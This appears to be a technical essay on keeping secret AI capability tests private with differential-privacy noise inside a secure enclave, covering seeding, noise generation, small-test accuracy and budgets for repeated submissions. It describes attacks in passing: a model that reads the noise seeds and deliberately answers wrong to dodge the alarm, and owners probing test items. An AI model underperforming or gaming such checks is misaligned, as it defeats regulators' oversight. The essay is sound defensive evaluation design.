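The test owner could require the enclave to pick the model's words at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns to them. But the model owner could then train the model to give one answer a probability so close to 1 that the random choice hardly ever changes the answer. The model owner could also train in variation that looks random but follows a sequence they know, and correct for it afterwards. The noise therefore has to come from a source that the model owner can neither switch off nor predict.

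### Who draws the noise

The model owner and the test owner both have a reason to tamper with the noise draw. In the running example, any draw of −5 or lower prevents the alarm, so the model owner benefits from low draws. A test owner who wants a rival's model withdrawn may prefer high draws, since a draw of +2 would raise the alarm for a model whose true score is 18.

The announced score alone can't prove that anyone cheated, because honest noise could have produced the same score. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, point out that a dishonest publisher can therefore blame the noise for a distorted score, and that revealing the noise to check would undo the privacy it provides.

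The draw must also stay secret from the model owner, who could otherwise subtract it from the announced score and recover the exact one. The test owner already knows the items, so learning the draw would reveal nothing new about the test, but it would give them a more precise score than the parties may have agreed to share.

### Joint seeds inside the enclave

The simplest solution is for both owners to supply the randomness. Before the test begins, each sends the enclave a long random number, called a seed, over an encrypted connection. The enclave combines the seeds with XOR, which gives a 1 where their bits differ and a 0 where they match, and generates the noise from the result. As long as one owner chose their seed at random and kept it secret, the other can neither steer nor predict the noise.

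Cankaya and colleagues propose a similar coin-flip procedure for a device that monitors traffic at a rival's data centre. Each side commits to a number before either reveals its own, and they combine the two with XOR. The procedure doesn't require a processor that both sides trust, but both sides see the combined number, so it can't by itself produce noise that must stay hidden from the model owner. Inside an enclave, neither side has to reveal its seed.

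The model must not be able to read the seeds either. If it could work out that the draw would be +3, it could get eight more questions wrong and lower the announced score from 27 to 19. The enclave should therefore keep the seeds out of the model's reach and combine them only after shutting the model down. Uninspected code of the kind Google ran in the 2026 pilot could also look for the seeds.

The enclave's signed fingerprint shows both owners that the program they approved made the draw, though they must still trust the chip maker and the cloud provider. Trask and colleagues note that the lowest layers of a chip's software are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them to check what they do. In the pilot, outsiders couldn't rebuild the operating system either, although its source code was public. But anyone who distrusts the enclave this much should not put a secret test or model into it.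 Joint seeding requires hardly any trust beyond what using the enclave already requires.

### Noise from several parties

Rivals who don't want to rely on one chip could spread the work across several computers. *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork et al., 2006) describes protocols in which a group generates noise together and no member learns the total noise.

One of their methods uses the number of heads in many fair coin flips as noise. This number follows a binomial distribution, which is close to a bell curve. Canonne and colleagues explain that this suits a group because if several members flip fair coins and add up their heads, the total is also binomial. Each member splits every flip into pieces and gives one to each of the others, so no small group can reconstruct the flip. The members split up the marks in the same way, then add the pieces together and reveal only the noisy score.

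The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the members cheat. Two rivals can't meet this condition on their own, because a single cheat would be half the group. They would need at least two more members, perhaps institutes in neutral countries, and would have to trust that at most one of the four cheats.

### Proving that the noise is fair

Biswas and Cormode's method works with only two parties, even if one of them cheats. The prover knows the marks and publishes the noisy score. The verifier checks that the noise is fair without learning what it was.

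The prover starts by choosing a long list of secret bits and sending the verifier a cryptographic commitment to each. A commitment hides the bit from the verifier and prevents the prover from changing it later. The prover also proves that each committed value is a 0 or a 1, without revealing which.

The two then toss a public coin for each envelope, using a commit-and-reveal procedure much like the one described above. The prover flips the secret bit if the coin shows 1 and leaves it unchanged if the coin shows 0. The final bits are fair even if the prover rigged the originals, because the prover committed to those before seeing the coins. The final bits are also secret, because the verifier never sees the originals.

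The prover adds the final bits to the score and announces the total. Anyone can then subtract the average of the noise from it. The verifier can combine the commitments into a commitment to the total, and use that to check the announced total without opening any individual commitment.

The proof shows that the prover drew the noise from the right distribution and added it correctly to the committed marks. It doesn't show that the marks came from running the right model on the right test. In Biswas and Cormode's setting, people commit to their own data before sending it in, but a test has no such independent source for each mark. An enclave, or something like it, would still have to attest that the marks came from the right run.

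The model owner can't be the prover, because the prover knows the noise. If the test owner is the prover, they learn the exact score and the mark on every item. The enclave could be the prover instead, which would keep the noise hidden from both owners. The proof would then show whether the chip had biased the noise, but not whether it had secretly leaked it.

The prover can also walk away after seeing the noise. Biswas and Cormode don't treat this as a breach, because the other party will notice and ignore the run. But a test owner who abandoned every run with a low draw would in effect choose the noise. The parties could agree in advance that a test owner who quits must accept a verdict of "no alarm".

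The method also assumes that neither side has unlimited computing power. Biswas and Cormode prove that every protocol of this kind needs such an assumption. Their protocol relies on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve, so a state that secretly had one could forge its noise.

Coin-flip noise is also less accurate than geometric noise on a small test. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, Biswas and Cormode's formula requires about 1,450 coins, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 19 points. This is far more coins than necessary. A direct calculation from the binomial probabilities shows that about 110 are enough, which reduces the standard deviation to about 5 points, still nearly four times that of geometric noise. If there are several provers, each has to add the full amount of noise in case the others add none.

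The protocol requires little computation. In a benchmark with a million records, its steps took about 19 seconds in total, not counting communication.

### How rounding errors can expose the score

An honest and secret draw can still fail to protect the items if the software generates it carelessly. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Software commonly produces Laplace noise by taking the logarithm of a random floating-point number. *Implementing the Exponential Mechanism with Base-2 Differential Privacy* (2019) explains that this leaves gaps, or values the noise can never take. The gaps move with the true score, so the last few digits of the announced score can rule out some true scores.

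Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, found this flaw in all four publicly available general-purpose systems for differentially private computation. Canonne and colleagues report that his attack could quickly reconstruct an entire dataset while the system recorded only a negligible loss of privacy.

A related flaw remained in later software. Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues examined three open-source libraries in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022): IBM's diffprivlib, SmartNoise Core and OpenDP. Floating-point numbers are spaced more finely near zero, so adding noise to a true count of 0 could produce a result with finer digits than any result possible from a true count of 1. At ε = 1, about a quarter of the outputs revealed the true count this way. A model owner could exploit the flaw with a version of the model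 that answers only the suspected question, so that its true score is 1 if the question is in the test and 0 if it isn't.

Mironov's fix, the snapping mechanism, rounds the noisy result to a coarse grid. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the example of ε = 1/32, where the only possible outputs are multiples of 32. On a 40-item test, that leaves 0, 32, and whatever the enclave substitutes for results above 40. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) suggests rounding Laplace noise to the nearest whole number as another option, and recommends that code reviewers check how the software generates random numbers.

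For a count, the enclave can draw geometric noise exactly, using only random bits and whole-number arithmetic, with a method described by Canonne and colleagues. At ε = 1, the method needs an event with a probability of exactly e^−1, or about 37%. To produce one, the program runs random trials that succeed with probability 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The chance that this failure comes on an odd-numbered trial is exactly e^−1.

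The program repeats the whole procedure until the event fails to happen. The size of the draw is the number of times the event happened before that. A fair coin then decides whether the draw is positive or negative. If the result is "minus zero", the program starts again, because otherwise zero would come up too often.

Large draws take slightly longer to generate, so someone who could time the program precisely might learn something about the noise. *Are We There Yet?* (2021) examines timing and floating-point attacks on differential privacy software. Canonne and colleagues suggest a fixed time limit, after which the program outputs zero. This adds a δ, which they calculate can be made extremely small with only milliseconds of extra running time. If the enclave also waits until the limit has passed before it announces anything, the timing no longer depends on the draw.

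## Accuracy lost when a test has a few dozen items

Adding noise of +2 to the number of correct answers changes the score by 0.2 percentage points on a 1,000-question test and by 5 points on a 40-question test. The size of the noise depends only on ε and on how much one item can change the number of correct answers, so it doesn't shrink when the test is shorter.

The chance that Laplace noise exceeds t items in either direction is e^(−εt), which falls to 5% when t is ln(20)/ε, or about 3/ε. So in 95% of releases, the released score is within about 3/ε items of the true one. The table shows this margin in percentage points.

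| Items in the test | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±300 | ±60 | ±30 | ±10 |
| 40 | ±75 | ±15 | ±7.5 | ±2.5 |
| 100 | ±30 | ±6 | ±3 | ±1 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±0.6 | ±0.3 | ±0.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the enclave could report our model's 60% score as anything from −15% to 135%. At ε = 1, the range is 52.5% to 67.5%, which is entirely above the alarm line. Geometric noise changes the score by a whole number of items, so its margins differ slightly. At ε = 1, it changes the score by at most three items about 97% of the time.

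### Noise and sampling error

A score from 40 questions is uncertain even without added noise, because the model might have done better or worse on other questions about the same subjects. If the model can answer 60% of all such questions, its score on a random 40 of them has a sampling error, measured as a standard deviation, of √(40 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 3.1 questions.

Kao and Reiter (2025), in *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy*, give the variance of a noisy proportion as

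p(1 − p)/n + 2/(n²ε²),

where p is the underlying ability and n the number of items. The first term is sampling error and the second is Laplace noise. Doubling the number of items halves the first term but quarters the second, so noise matters most on short tests.

For a model with 60% ability, the privacy noise and the sampling error have equal standard deviations at an ε of about 0.9 with ten items, 0.45 with 40 items, and 0.09 with 1,000 items. The next table uses geometric noise on the 40-item test. Its third column gives the number of items a noise-free test would need for the same precision, and the last gives the chance that a model with 60% ability does not trigger the alarm.

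| ε | Standard deviation of noise and sampling together | Equally precise noise-free test | Chance of no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 3.1 items | 40 items | 7.4% |
| 3 | 3.1 items | 40 items | 7.5% |
| 1 | 3.4 items | 34 items | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 items | 22 items | 13.2% |
| 0.1 | 14.5 items | 2 items | 33.3% |

A single release at ε = 1 widens the total uncertainty by about a tenth, which is like losing six of the 40 questions. Anyone who already accepts a 40-item test has little reason to object to that loss. At ε = 0.1, the 40-item test is only about as precise as a two-item test without added noise.

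The sampling error may be larger than this formula gives, because test questions often come in groups. If the test has eight scenarios with five questions each, and marks within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the sampling standard deviation rises from 3.1 to 4.6 items, and the privacy noise at ε = 1 matters even less. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that methods that ignore such groups give error bars that are too narrow.

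### When the items are all that matters

The comparison with sampling error assumes that the 40 items represent a larger set of possible questions, which isn't always true. A state might want to know whether a model can break into ten particular systems that run its power grid. Because the test covers all ten, there is no sampling error, and the uncertainty in the announced count comes only from the added noise and any variation in the model's performance.

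The same is true if an agreement defines a dangerous model as one that gets 20 of these 40 items right. A company whose model has a true score of 19 could fairly complain about a false alarm, even if the model might have scored 22 on a different set of questions.

Sampling error also shrinks when two versions of a model take the same test. Bowyer and colleagues explain that an unusually hard set of questions usually lowers both scores, so much of its effect disappears from the difference. The privacy noise doesn't cancel, because the enclave draws it afresh for each release. At ε = 1, the announced scores of two versions with identical true scores will differ by at least three items about one time in six. The noise may therefore be a bigger problem for a regulator checking whether retraining has removed a dangerous ability than for one testing a model once. Two releases also use up more of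 the privacy budget, which the next section covers.

### Mistakes at the alarm line

Suppose the agreement does define danger by the true score on these 40 items. Our model then escapes the alarm only if the draw is −5 or lower. With a = e^−ε, the probabilities of geometric noise add up to

P(Z ≤ −5) = a⁵/(1 + a).

Suppose a test flags any model with a released score of 20 or higher, and two-sided geometric noise is added to each true score before release. A dangerous model with a true score of 24 is missed if the noise is −5 or lower. The chance of this is 0.5% at ε = 1, 5% at ε = 0.5 and 32% at ε = 0.1. A harmless model with a true score of 15 has the same chance of setting off a false alarm, because that takes noise of +5 or higher. In general, the chance of a wrong verdict is aᵏ/(1 + a), where a = e^(−ε) and k is the distance in items from the model's true score to the nearest score on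 the other side of the threshold.

| True score | Wrong verdict at ε = 1 | At ε = 0.5 | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 19 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| 21 or 18 | 9.9% | 22.9% | 43.0% |
| 22 or 17 | 3.6% | 13.9% | 38.9% |
| 24 or 15 | 0.5% | 5.1% | 31.8% |
| 29 or 10 | 0.003% | 0.4% | 19.3% |

At ε = 0.1, the test result is unreliable at every score. Even a model that answers all 40 questions correctly fails to trigger the alarm 6% of the time, and one that answers none correctly triggers it 7% of the time.

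A different noise distribution could not remove the errors in the top row. Neighbouring tests can give scores of 20 and 19, and differential privacy limits how much the chance of an alarm can differ between them. If the chance at 19 is 10%, then at ε = 1 the chance at 20 can be at most 27%, so the enclave would miss the dangerous model at least 73% of the time. If a false alarm at 19 and a miss at 20 are equally likely, each must have a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 26.9% at ε = 1. Geometric noise achieves this minimum.

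The parties can still choose which error to make less likely. If they still define a true score of 20 or more as dangerous but raise the alarm when the announced score is at least 18, the chance of missing a model with a true score of 24 drops from 0.5% to 0.07% at ε = 1. The chance of a false alarm for a model with a true score of 15 rises from 0.5% to 3.6%. Rivals would have to negotiate the alarm threshold, since the two errors harm different parties.

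### What a noisy score says about ability

More often, regulators want to know the model's underlying ability, so they must allow for both the added noise and sampling error. The usual question is whether the score is high enough to show that the model can answer more than half of all such questions. Statisticians answer it with a p-value, the chance that a model that can answer exactly half would score at least this high.

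Awan and Slavković (2018), in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data*, derived an ε-differentially private test that can be used to check whether a model's ability is above a threshold. Among all ε-differentially private tests with the same false positive rate, it is the most likely to detect a model whose ability is above the threshold, however far above it is.

Under differential privacy, when the true score rises by one item, the chance of a positive verdict can grow by a factor of at most e^ε, and the chance of a negative verdict can shrink by a factor of at most e^ε. High scores are better evidence of ability than low ones, so the best procedure raises the chance of a positive verdict with the score as fast as both limits allow. Awan and Slavković show that adding geometric noise and a random fraction between −½ and ½ to the score, then comparing the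 total with a fixed cut-off, produces this curve. The fraction allows the false-positive rate to be exactly 5%, for example, which is usually impossible with whole numbers alone.

For each possible true score, the regulator multiplies the binomial probability that a model with 50% ability would get it by the probability that the score would be at least the announced one after noise is added. The sum of these products is the p-value. For an announced 24, the p-value is about 13% without noise and 15% with geometric noise at ε = 1. Neither is convincing evidence that the model can answer more than half of such questions. The p-value falls below 5% only if the announced score is at least 26 without noise, or 27 with geometric noise at ε = 1. With the extra fraction, most announced scores of 26 would also pass.

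A cautious regulator might instead ask for evidence that the model is *below* 50%. By symmetry, this requires a score of 14 or less without noise, or 13 or less with it. Scores from 14 to 26 are therefore inconclusive at ε = 1, but scores from 15 to 25 would be inconclusive even if the enclave published them exactly. The range is wide mostly because the test has only 40 questions.

### Error bars for small tests

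A range of plausible abilities is often more useful than a p-value, and anyone can compute such a range from the noisy score the enclave has already released. *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2019) shows how to use the same noisy count to construct one-sided ranges that are the most accurate possible under the privacy limit. These suit a regulator who wants to say only that the ability is at least some figure. The best two-sided ranges are harder to compute, so the paper also gives practical approximations.

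Kao and Reiter compared several ways to compute a two-sided range and favour a Bayesian method. The regulator starts with a belief about the model's ability before the test, for example that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For each possible ability, the regulator calculates how likely the announced score would be, summing over all 41 true scores that could have produced it, then reweights the abilities by these likelihoods and cuts 2.5% of the probability off each end.

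This method gives a range of about 45% to 74% for an exact score of 24. If the announced score is 24 after noise is added at ε = 1, the range is about 43% to 75%. At ε = 0.1, it is about 10% to 95%, so the regulator learns very little.

In Kao and Reiter's simulations with 100 items and a true ability of 50%, the ranges averaged 56 percentage points wide at ε = 0.1, 22 points at ε = 0.5 and 19 points at ε = 5. With 1,000 items, they averaged 8 points at ε = 0.1. Kao and Reiter conclude that the ranges at 100 items and ε = 0.1 are arguably too wide to be useful.

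A common shortcut for a 95% range is the score plus or minus about two standard deviations. This relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues argue against this shortcut for AI evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, these ranges contained the true ability only 92.5% of the time at 100 items, and less often on shorter tests.

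The shortcut fails most visibly at the extremes. If a model gets all ten questions right, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut gives a range from 100% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation gives roughly 72% to 99.8%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian ranges or the Wilson interval, an older formula that also works well on short tests. They accept that the shortcut is usually adequate when its assumptions hold, but note that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse on large tests.

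Adding noise makes the shortcut even less reliable. Kao and Reiter tried widening its ranges by the variance of the noise. With 100 items, an ability of 10% and ε = 0.1, almost 90% of the ranges included impossible values below 0% or above 100%. The Wilson interval has the same problem when noise is added, so Bowyer and colleagues' advice to use it applies only to exact scores. Awan and Slavković also found that a bell-curve test on 30 items at ε = 1 gave too many false positives when the threshold was low and too few when it was high. A regulator may well choose a low threshold for a dangerous ability, to find out whether a model can do even a tenth of the tasks.

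### The bias from trimming impossible scores

Trimming a noisy score of 43 to 40 on a 40-item test, or −2 to 0, doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it biases the scores. Geometric and Laplace noise average to zero because high and low draws balance. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022) shows that setting negative values to zero raises the average, because the low draws no longer fully offset the high ones.

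On the 40-item test at ε = 0.1, a model with no correct answers would have an average announced score of about 4.9 after trimming, and a model with 38 would average about 34. Trimming lowers our model's average only from 24 to 23.4, because its true score is far from both ends of the range. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) gives a general bound on this kind of bias, which shrinks rapidly as the true value moves away from the limit. At ε = 1 the bias is at most about 0.4 items.

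A better adjustment can reduce the bias, but *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that any rule for turning Laplace-noised values into non-negative ones is biased for some true value.

Releasing the untrimmed figure avoids the bias, and the US Census Bureau does this with its noisy counts from the 2020 census. Kao and Reiter's methods assume untrimmed figures, though they also explain how to adapt the methods to trimmed ones. The enclave can add a trimmed version for readers who would find "−2 out of 40" confusing. Trimming doesn't affect the alarm, since a score above 40 or below 0 stays on the same side of 20. It matters mainly to people who average several scores or try to estimate a very low ability.

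### Scores by topic

A single total can hide a high score on one topic, which may be what a regulator most needs to know. A model with 22 correct answers might have got all ten cyberattack questions right and four out of ten on each of three other topics. AI companies already judge such topics separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 assesses chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and cyberattacks separately, and reaches different conclusions for each.

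If the test has four topics of ten items each, every subscore needs as much noise as the total would. At ε = 1, the 95% margin from the noise is still three items, which is 30 percentage points on a ten-item topic. If the model's true accuracy on a topic is 60%, noise and sampling error are about equally large, and together they have a standard deviation of about 21 points. A published score of 6 out of 10 therefore shows only that the model is probably neither very bad nor very good at that topic.

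Releasing all four subscores at ε = 1 each gives the same privacy guarantee as releasing one, as long as each question's topic is fixed. Replacing a biology question with another biology question changes only the biology subscore. Kao and Reiter call this parallel composition. But if the replacement could be a cyberattack question, two subscores could change, and the guarantee would weaken to ε = 2. The parties should agree publicly on how many questions each topic has and which positions in the test it occupies.

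The regulator can add the four noisy subscores to get a total, but it would contain four draws of noise instead of one. At ε = 1, the total's noise has a standard deviation of 2.7 items rather than 1.4. Asking the enclave for a separate, more accurate total would use more of the privacy budget. If some topics matter more than others, the regulator may prefer a weighted average. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Proportions under Stratified Random Sampling* (2023) gives three methods for estimating an overall proportion from separate groups, with error bars that account for the added noise.

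Separate alarm lines also create more chances for a false alarm. Suppose the line for each of the four topics is 5 out of 10, and a model's true score is 2 on each. At ε = 1, each subscore has a 3.6% chance of setting off an alarm, and the chance that at least one does is about 14%.

### How small real tests are

Forty items is a realistic size for a dangerous-capability test. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, has 40. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company ran 35 of them because of infrastructure limits. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average success rate of 96%. Cybench is public, so its scores need no noise. On a secret 35-item test, noise at ε = 1 would have a margin of about 8.6 percentage points and would put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of Opus 4.6 about one time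 in five.

Bowyer and colleagues find that small tests are becoming more common in AI evaluation generally, because realistic tasks with carefully checked answers are expensive to write. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, uses 75 Kaggle competitions. FrontierMath has around 300 mathematics problems, but it divides them into 23 categories, some with fewer than three.

Tests of long tasks tend to be even smaller. CyScenarioBench consists of ten long cyberattack scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once and succeeded in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating attempts averages out some of the chance variation in a model's results, but it doesn't reduce the noise that privacy requires. Each scenario's average score can still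 fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so replacing one scenario can change the total by a whole point.

The gap between those two models is 3.2 scenarios. With separate Laplace noise at ε = 1 on each score, the weaker model would come out ahead about 5% of the time, so the noisy scores would usually show which model was stronger. They would be much less useful for estimating how much stronger it was. The exact scores suggest that Astra succeeds 2.2 times as often, but a noisy version of the smaller score, 2.7, would be zero or negative about 3% of the time, which would make the ratio meaningless. Shoham and Ligett (2026) show in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* that ratios of noisy counts can be noticeably biased, and they derive error bars that widen appropriately when samples are small.

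A company may also use several small tests rather than one large one. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on five cyber evaluations, including CyScenarioBench, and on tests by the UK AI Security Institute. If all of these tests were secret, each score would need its own noise.

Some of the institute's hardest tests each amount to a single item. The institute builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in two of ten attempts. It also reports that no model had finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system.

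GPT-5.5 scores 0.2 out of 1 on the cyber range The Last Ones. If that range were the only item in a test, Laplace noise at ε = 1 would have an average size of 1. A yes-or-no verdict would do a little better. But replacing the only item replaces the whole test, so differential privacy limits how much the probability of a "yes" can differ between a range the model can complete and one it can't. At ε = 1, a verdict that is equally reliable in both cases can be right at most 73% of the time. At ε = 3, it could be right 95% of the time, but the model owner could then become 95% confident about which of two candidate ranges the enclave had used.

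Counting the ten attempts as ten items wouldn't help, because replacing the range could change the result of every attempt. The count would have a sensitivity of 10 and need ten times the noise. Counting the 32 steps has a similar problem. Noise of about one step would protect the details of a single step at ε = 1. But if the test owner wants to hide which network the range imitates, the same noise would give a guarantee of only ε = 32, because changing the network could change all 32 steps.

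## Privacy accounting across repeated submissions

The calculations so far assume that a model takes the test once. But a company normally develops many versions of a model and may want a score for each. The clearest public count comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025. It found ten unreleased versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, plus another 16 from Meta on the site's image leaderboard.

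In its reply, Arena, as the site is now called, disputed how much this testing raises a developer's score but did not contest the count. It added that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. The case shows how many submissions one release can generate, but it isn't evidence about leaks from a secret test, because Arena measures popularity and its questions come from the public. If an enclave announced a score for each of 27 versions at ε = 1, the total would be ε = 27, which gives almost no protection.

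### Averaging and stored answers

Suppose again that the model owner knows the true score is 24 if a certain question is in the test and 23 if it isn't. At ε = 1, the owner can use an announced score to guess whether the question is in the test and be right 73% of the time. If the owner submits the same model 11 times and the enclave draws fresh noise each time, the majority of the guesses will be right 95% of the time. With 21 submissions, the majority will be right 99% of the time.

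Storing scores helps only when the owner resubmits identical weights. The enclave can store each model's first score with a fingerprint of its weights, and repeat that score if the fingerprint matches. Repeating a score reveals nothing new, so it causes no further privacy loss. But the owner can change the last digit of one weight, which changes the fingerprint but not the model's answers. The owner of a model with billions of weights can make a practically unlimited number of such copies.

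It would be worse for the enclave to compare the marks instead, and repeat the stored score whenever a new version gets exactly the same items right. Suppose the owner submits a second version that differs only in getting the suspected question wrong. If the question isn't in the test, the marks are identical and the enclave repeats the stored score. If the question is in the test, the enclave draws new noise, and at ε = 1 there is an 82% chance that the new score differs from the old one, which would prove that the question is in the test.

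Reusing one noise draw for every version also fails, because the owner can cancel the noise by subtracting one announced score from another. The enclave therefore has to draw new noise for every model that isn't identical to an earlier one, and count each draw against the privacy budget.

### How the charges add up

If the enclave releases one result at ε₁ and another at ε₂, replacing a question changes the likelihood of the first by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and that of the second by at most e^ε₂. The likelihood of seeing both changes by at most the product of the two, so the ε values add:

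ε_total = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k.

Under basic composition, the ε values of repeated releases add up, as do any δ values. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) points out that this holds even if the model owner designs each model after seeing the earlier results. Starting from even odds, an owner could reach 88% confidence after two releases at ε = 1 and 95% after three. To keep the total at ε = 1 over ten submissions, the enclave can use only ε = 0.1 for each.

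Basic composition guards against the case where all the clues agree, which rarely happens because most of the right and wrong clues usually cancel. At ε = 0.1, each clue is right 52.5% of the time. The owner reaches the 73% ceiling for a total of ε = 1 only if all ten clues agree. When the question is in the test, all ten clues indicate that it is about once in 630 attempts. With 100 releases at ε = 0.01, the chance that all the clues are right is about 1 in 10³⁰.

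Advanced composition takes advantage of this by using δ to ignore the rarest runs of luck. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, give a version that, for k releases at the same ε, becomes

ε_total = ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

With geometric noise, each release moves the logarithm of the owner's odds up or down by ε. The last term of the formula is the average drift towards the truth over k releases. The square-root term allows for chance and grows more slowly than the number of releases, because upward and downward moves partly offset each other.

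When there are few releases, advanced composition requires more noise than basic composition. At a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would give each of ten submissions only ε = 0.065, compared with 0.1 under basic composition. With these values, advanced composition permits less noise only when there are at least 25 submissions.

Gaussian noise allows tighter accounts. *Concentrated differential privacy* measures the cost of a release by a number ρ (rho), which limits how large the likelihood ratios between neighbouring tests can be on a certain kind of average. A score with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ costs ρ = 1/(2σ²). These costs add, and Whitehouse and colleagues quote the conversion back to the usual terms:

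ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

*Gaussian differential privacy* avoids the loss in that conversion. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, describe a release as μ-GDP if telling two neighbouring tests apart is at least as hard as telling a draw from a standard bell curve from a draw from the same curve moved along by μ. A score with Gaussian noise has μ = 1/σ, and several releases combine as

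μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

The squares add because ten noisy copies of the same score tell the owner exactly as much as their average, and averaging ten copies divides the noise by √10. The exact conversion, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, is

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

A privacy budget of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to a total μ of 0.268, so each of k submissions needs noise with a standard deviation of 3.73√k items.

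### Ten submissions on a 40-item test

The table shows the standard deviation, in items, of the noise on each score when all submissions together must stay within ε = 1. The last three columns also use δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Submissions | Laplace noise, basic composition | Laplace noise, advanced composition | Gaussian noise, concentrated account | Gaussian noise, exact account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
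| 10 | 14.1 | 21.9 | 15.5 | 11.8 |
| 27 | 38.2 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 19.4 |
| 100 | 141.4 | 69.3 | 49.0 | 37.3 |

From the seventh submission on, Gaussian noise with exact accounting has the smallest standard deviation. At ten submissions, it is still 11.8 items, the same as the standard deviation of a number picked at random from 0 to 40. At 100 submissions, exact accounting reduces the standard deviation from 141 items to 37, which is still nearly the length of the 40-item test.

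Gaussian noise hardly improves the verdicts. With 100 submissions, a model with a true score of 24 goes unflagged 48% of the time under geometric noise and 45% under Gaussian noise, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With ten submissions, Gaussian noise does worse, at 35% against 32%, despite its smaller standard deviation. This is because geometric noise has a sharper peak at zero and the alarm threshold is only a few items away from the true score. The better theorems reduce the noise most when there are so many submissions that the score is useless anyway.

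Part of the trouble comes from how the parties state the privacy limit. A model owner who starts at even odds and sees all ten Gaussian scores in the table would guess correctly whether a question is in the test about 55% of the time, whereas one geometric release at ε = 1 allows 73%. If the test owner can tolerate 73%, Gaussian noise of 2.6 items on each of the ten scores is enough, and the model with 24 correct answers is missed only 4% of the time. In the usual notation this is about ε = 5.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which sounds alarming. The ten scores do carry a risk that a single geometric release at ε = 1 rules out. When the question is in the test, they would leave the model owner more than 95% sure of it about 4% of the time.

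### When later choices depend on earlier results

The standard theorems let the model owner choose each model in response to earlier scores, but they require the number of submissions and the ε of each one to be fixed in advance. A regulator may prefer to decide these along the way, for example by running a noisy, low-ε check on each new version and a more precise, higher-ε one only if the result is close to the alarm threshold.

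Rogers and colleagues introduced two tools for tracking privacy loss across repeated submissions. A *privacy filter* blocks any release that would push the total loss above an agreed limit. A *privacy odometer* has no set limit and reports an upper bound on the loss so far. When the parties are rivals, a filter is the natural choice, because an odometer would only show the test owner how much information might already have leaked.

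Simply adding the ε values as they come is valid for both tools. Putting them into the advanced formula is not, as Rogers and colleagues show. Its allowance for luck applies to a number of releases fixed beforehand, and an owner who can decide when to stop gets many chances to catch a lucky streak. They built a valid filter with the same growth rate but larger constants, and proved that an odometer must sometimes do slightly worse than a filter. Whitehouse and colleagues later removed the extra constants from the filter. Theirs allows another release as long as

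√(2 ln(1/δ) Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ ε_total,

where the sums include the proposed release. For a total of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the squares of the individual ε values can add up to about 0.042.

The Gaussian rule works unchanged as a filter. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that the enclave can continue as long as the sum of the squared μ values does not exceed the square of the agreed total. In our example, the squared total is 0.0719. A rough check with noise of 10 items uses 1/10², or 0.01, and a more precise one with noise of 5 items uses 0.04. This leaves about 0.0219, so the enclave would have to refuse a second check with noise of 5 items but could still release a score with noise of 6.8 items.

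Both 2026 papers independently prove that the same does not hold for every kind of noise, even if the enclave tracks the full range of clues each release could give, with their probabilities, instead of a single number. Suppose the budget has room for either of two follow-up tests, one that occasionally gives a strong clue and one that often gives a weak clue. The model owner may learn more by using the first result to choose between them than by fixing either choice in advance. Regehr and colleagues show that this can exceed the budget only by a limited amount, but an enclave that uses Gaussian noise throughout avoids the problem.

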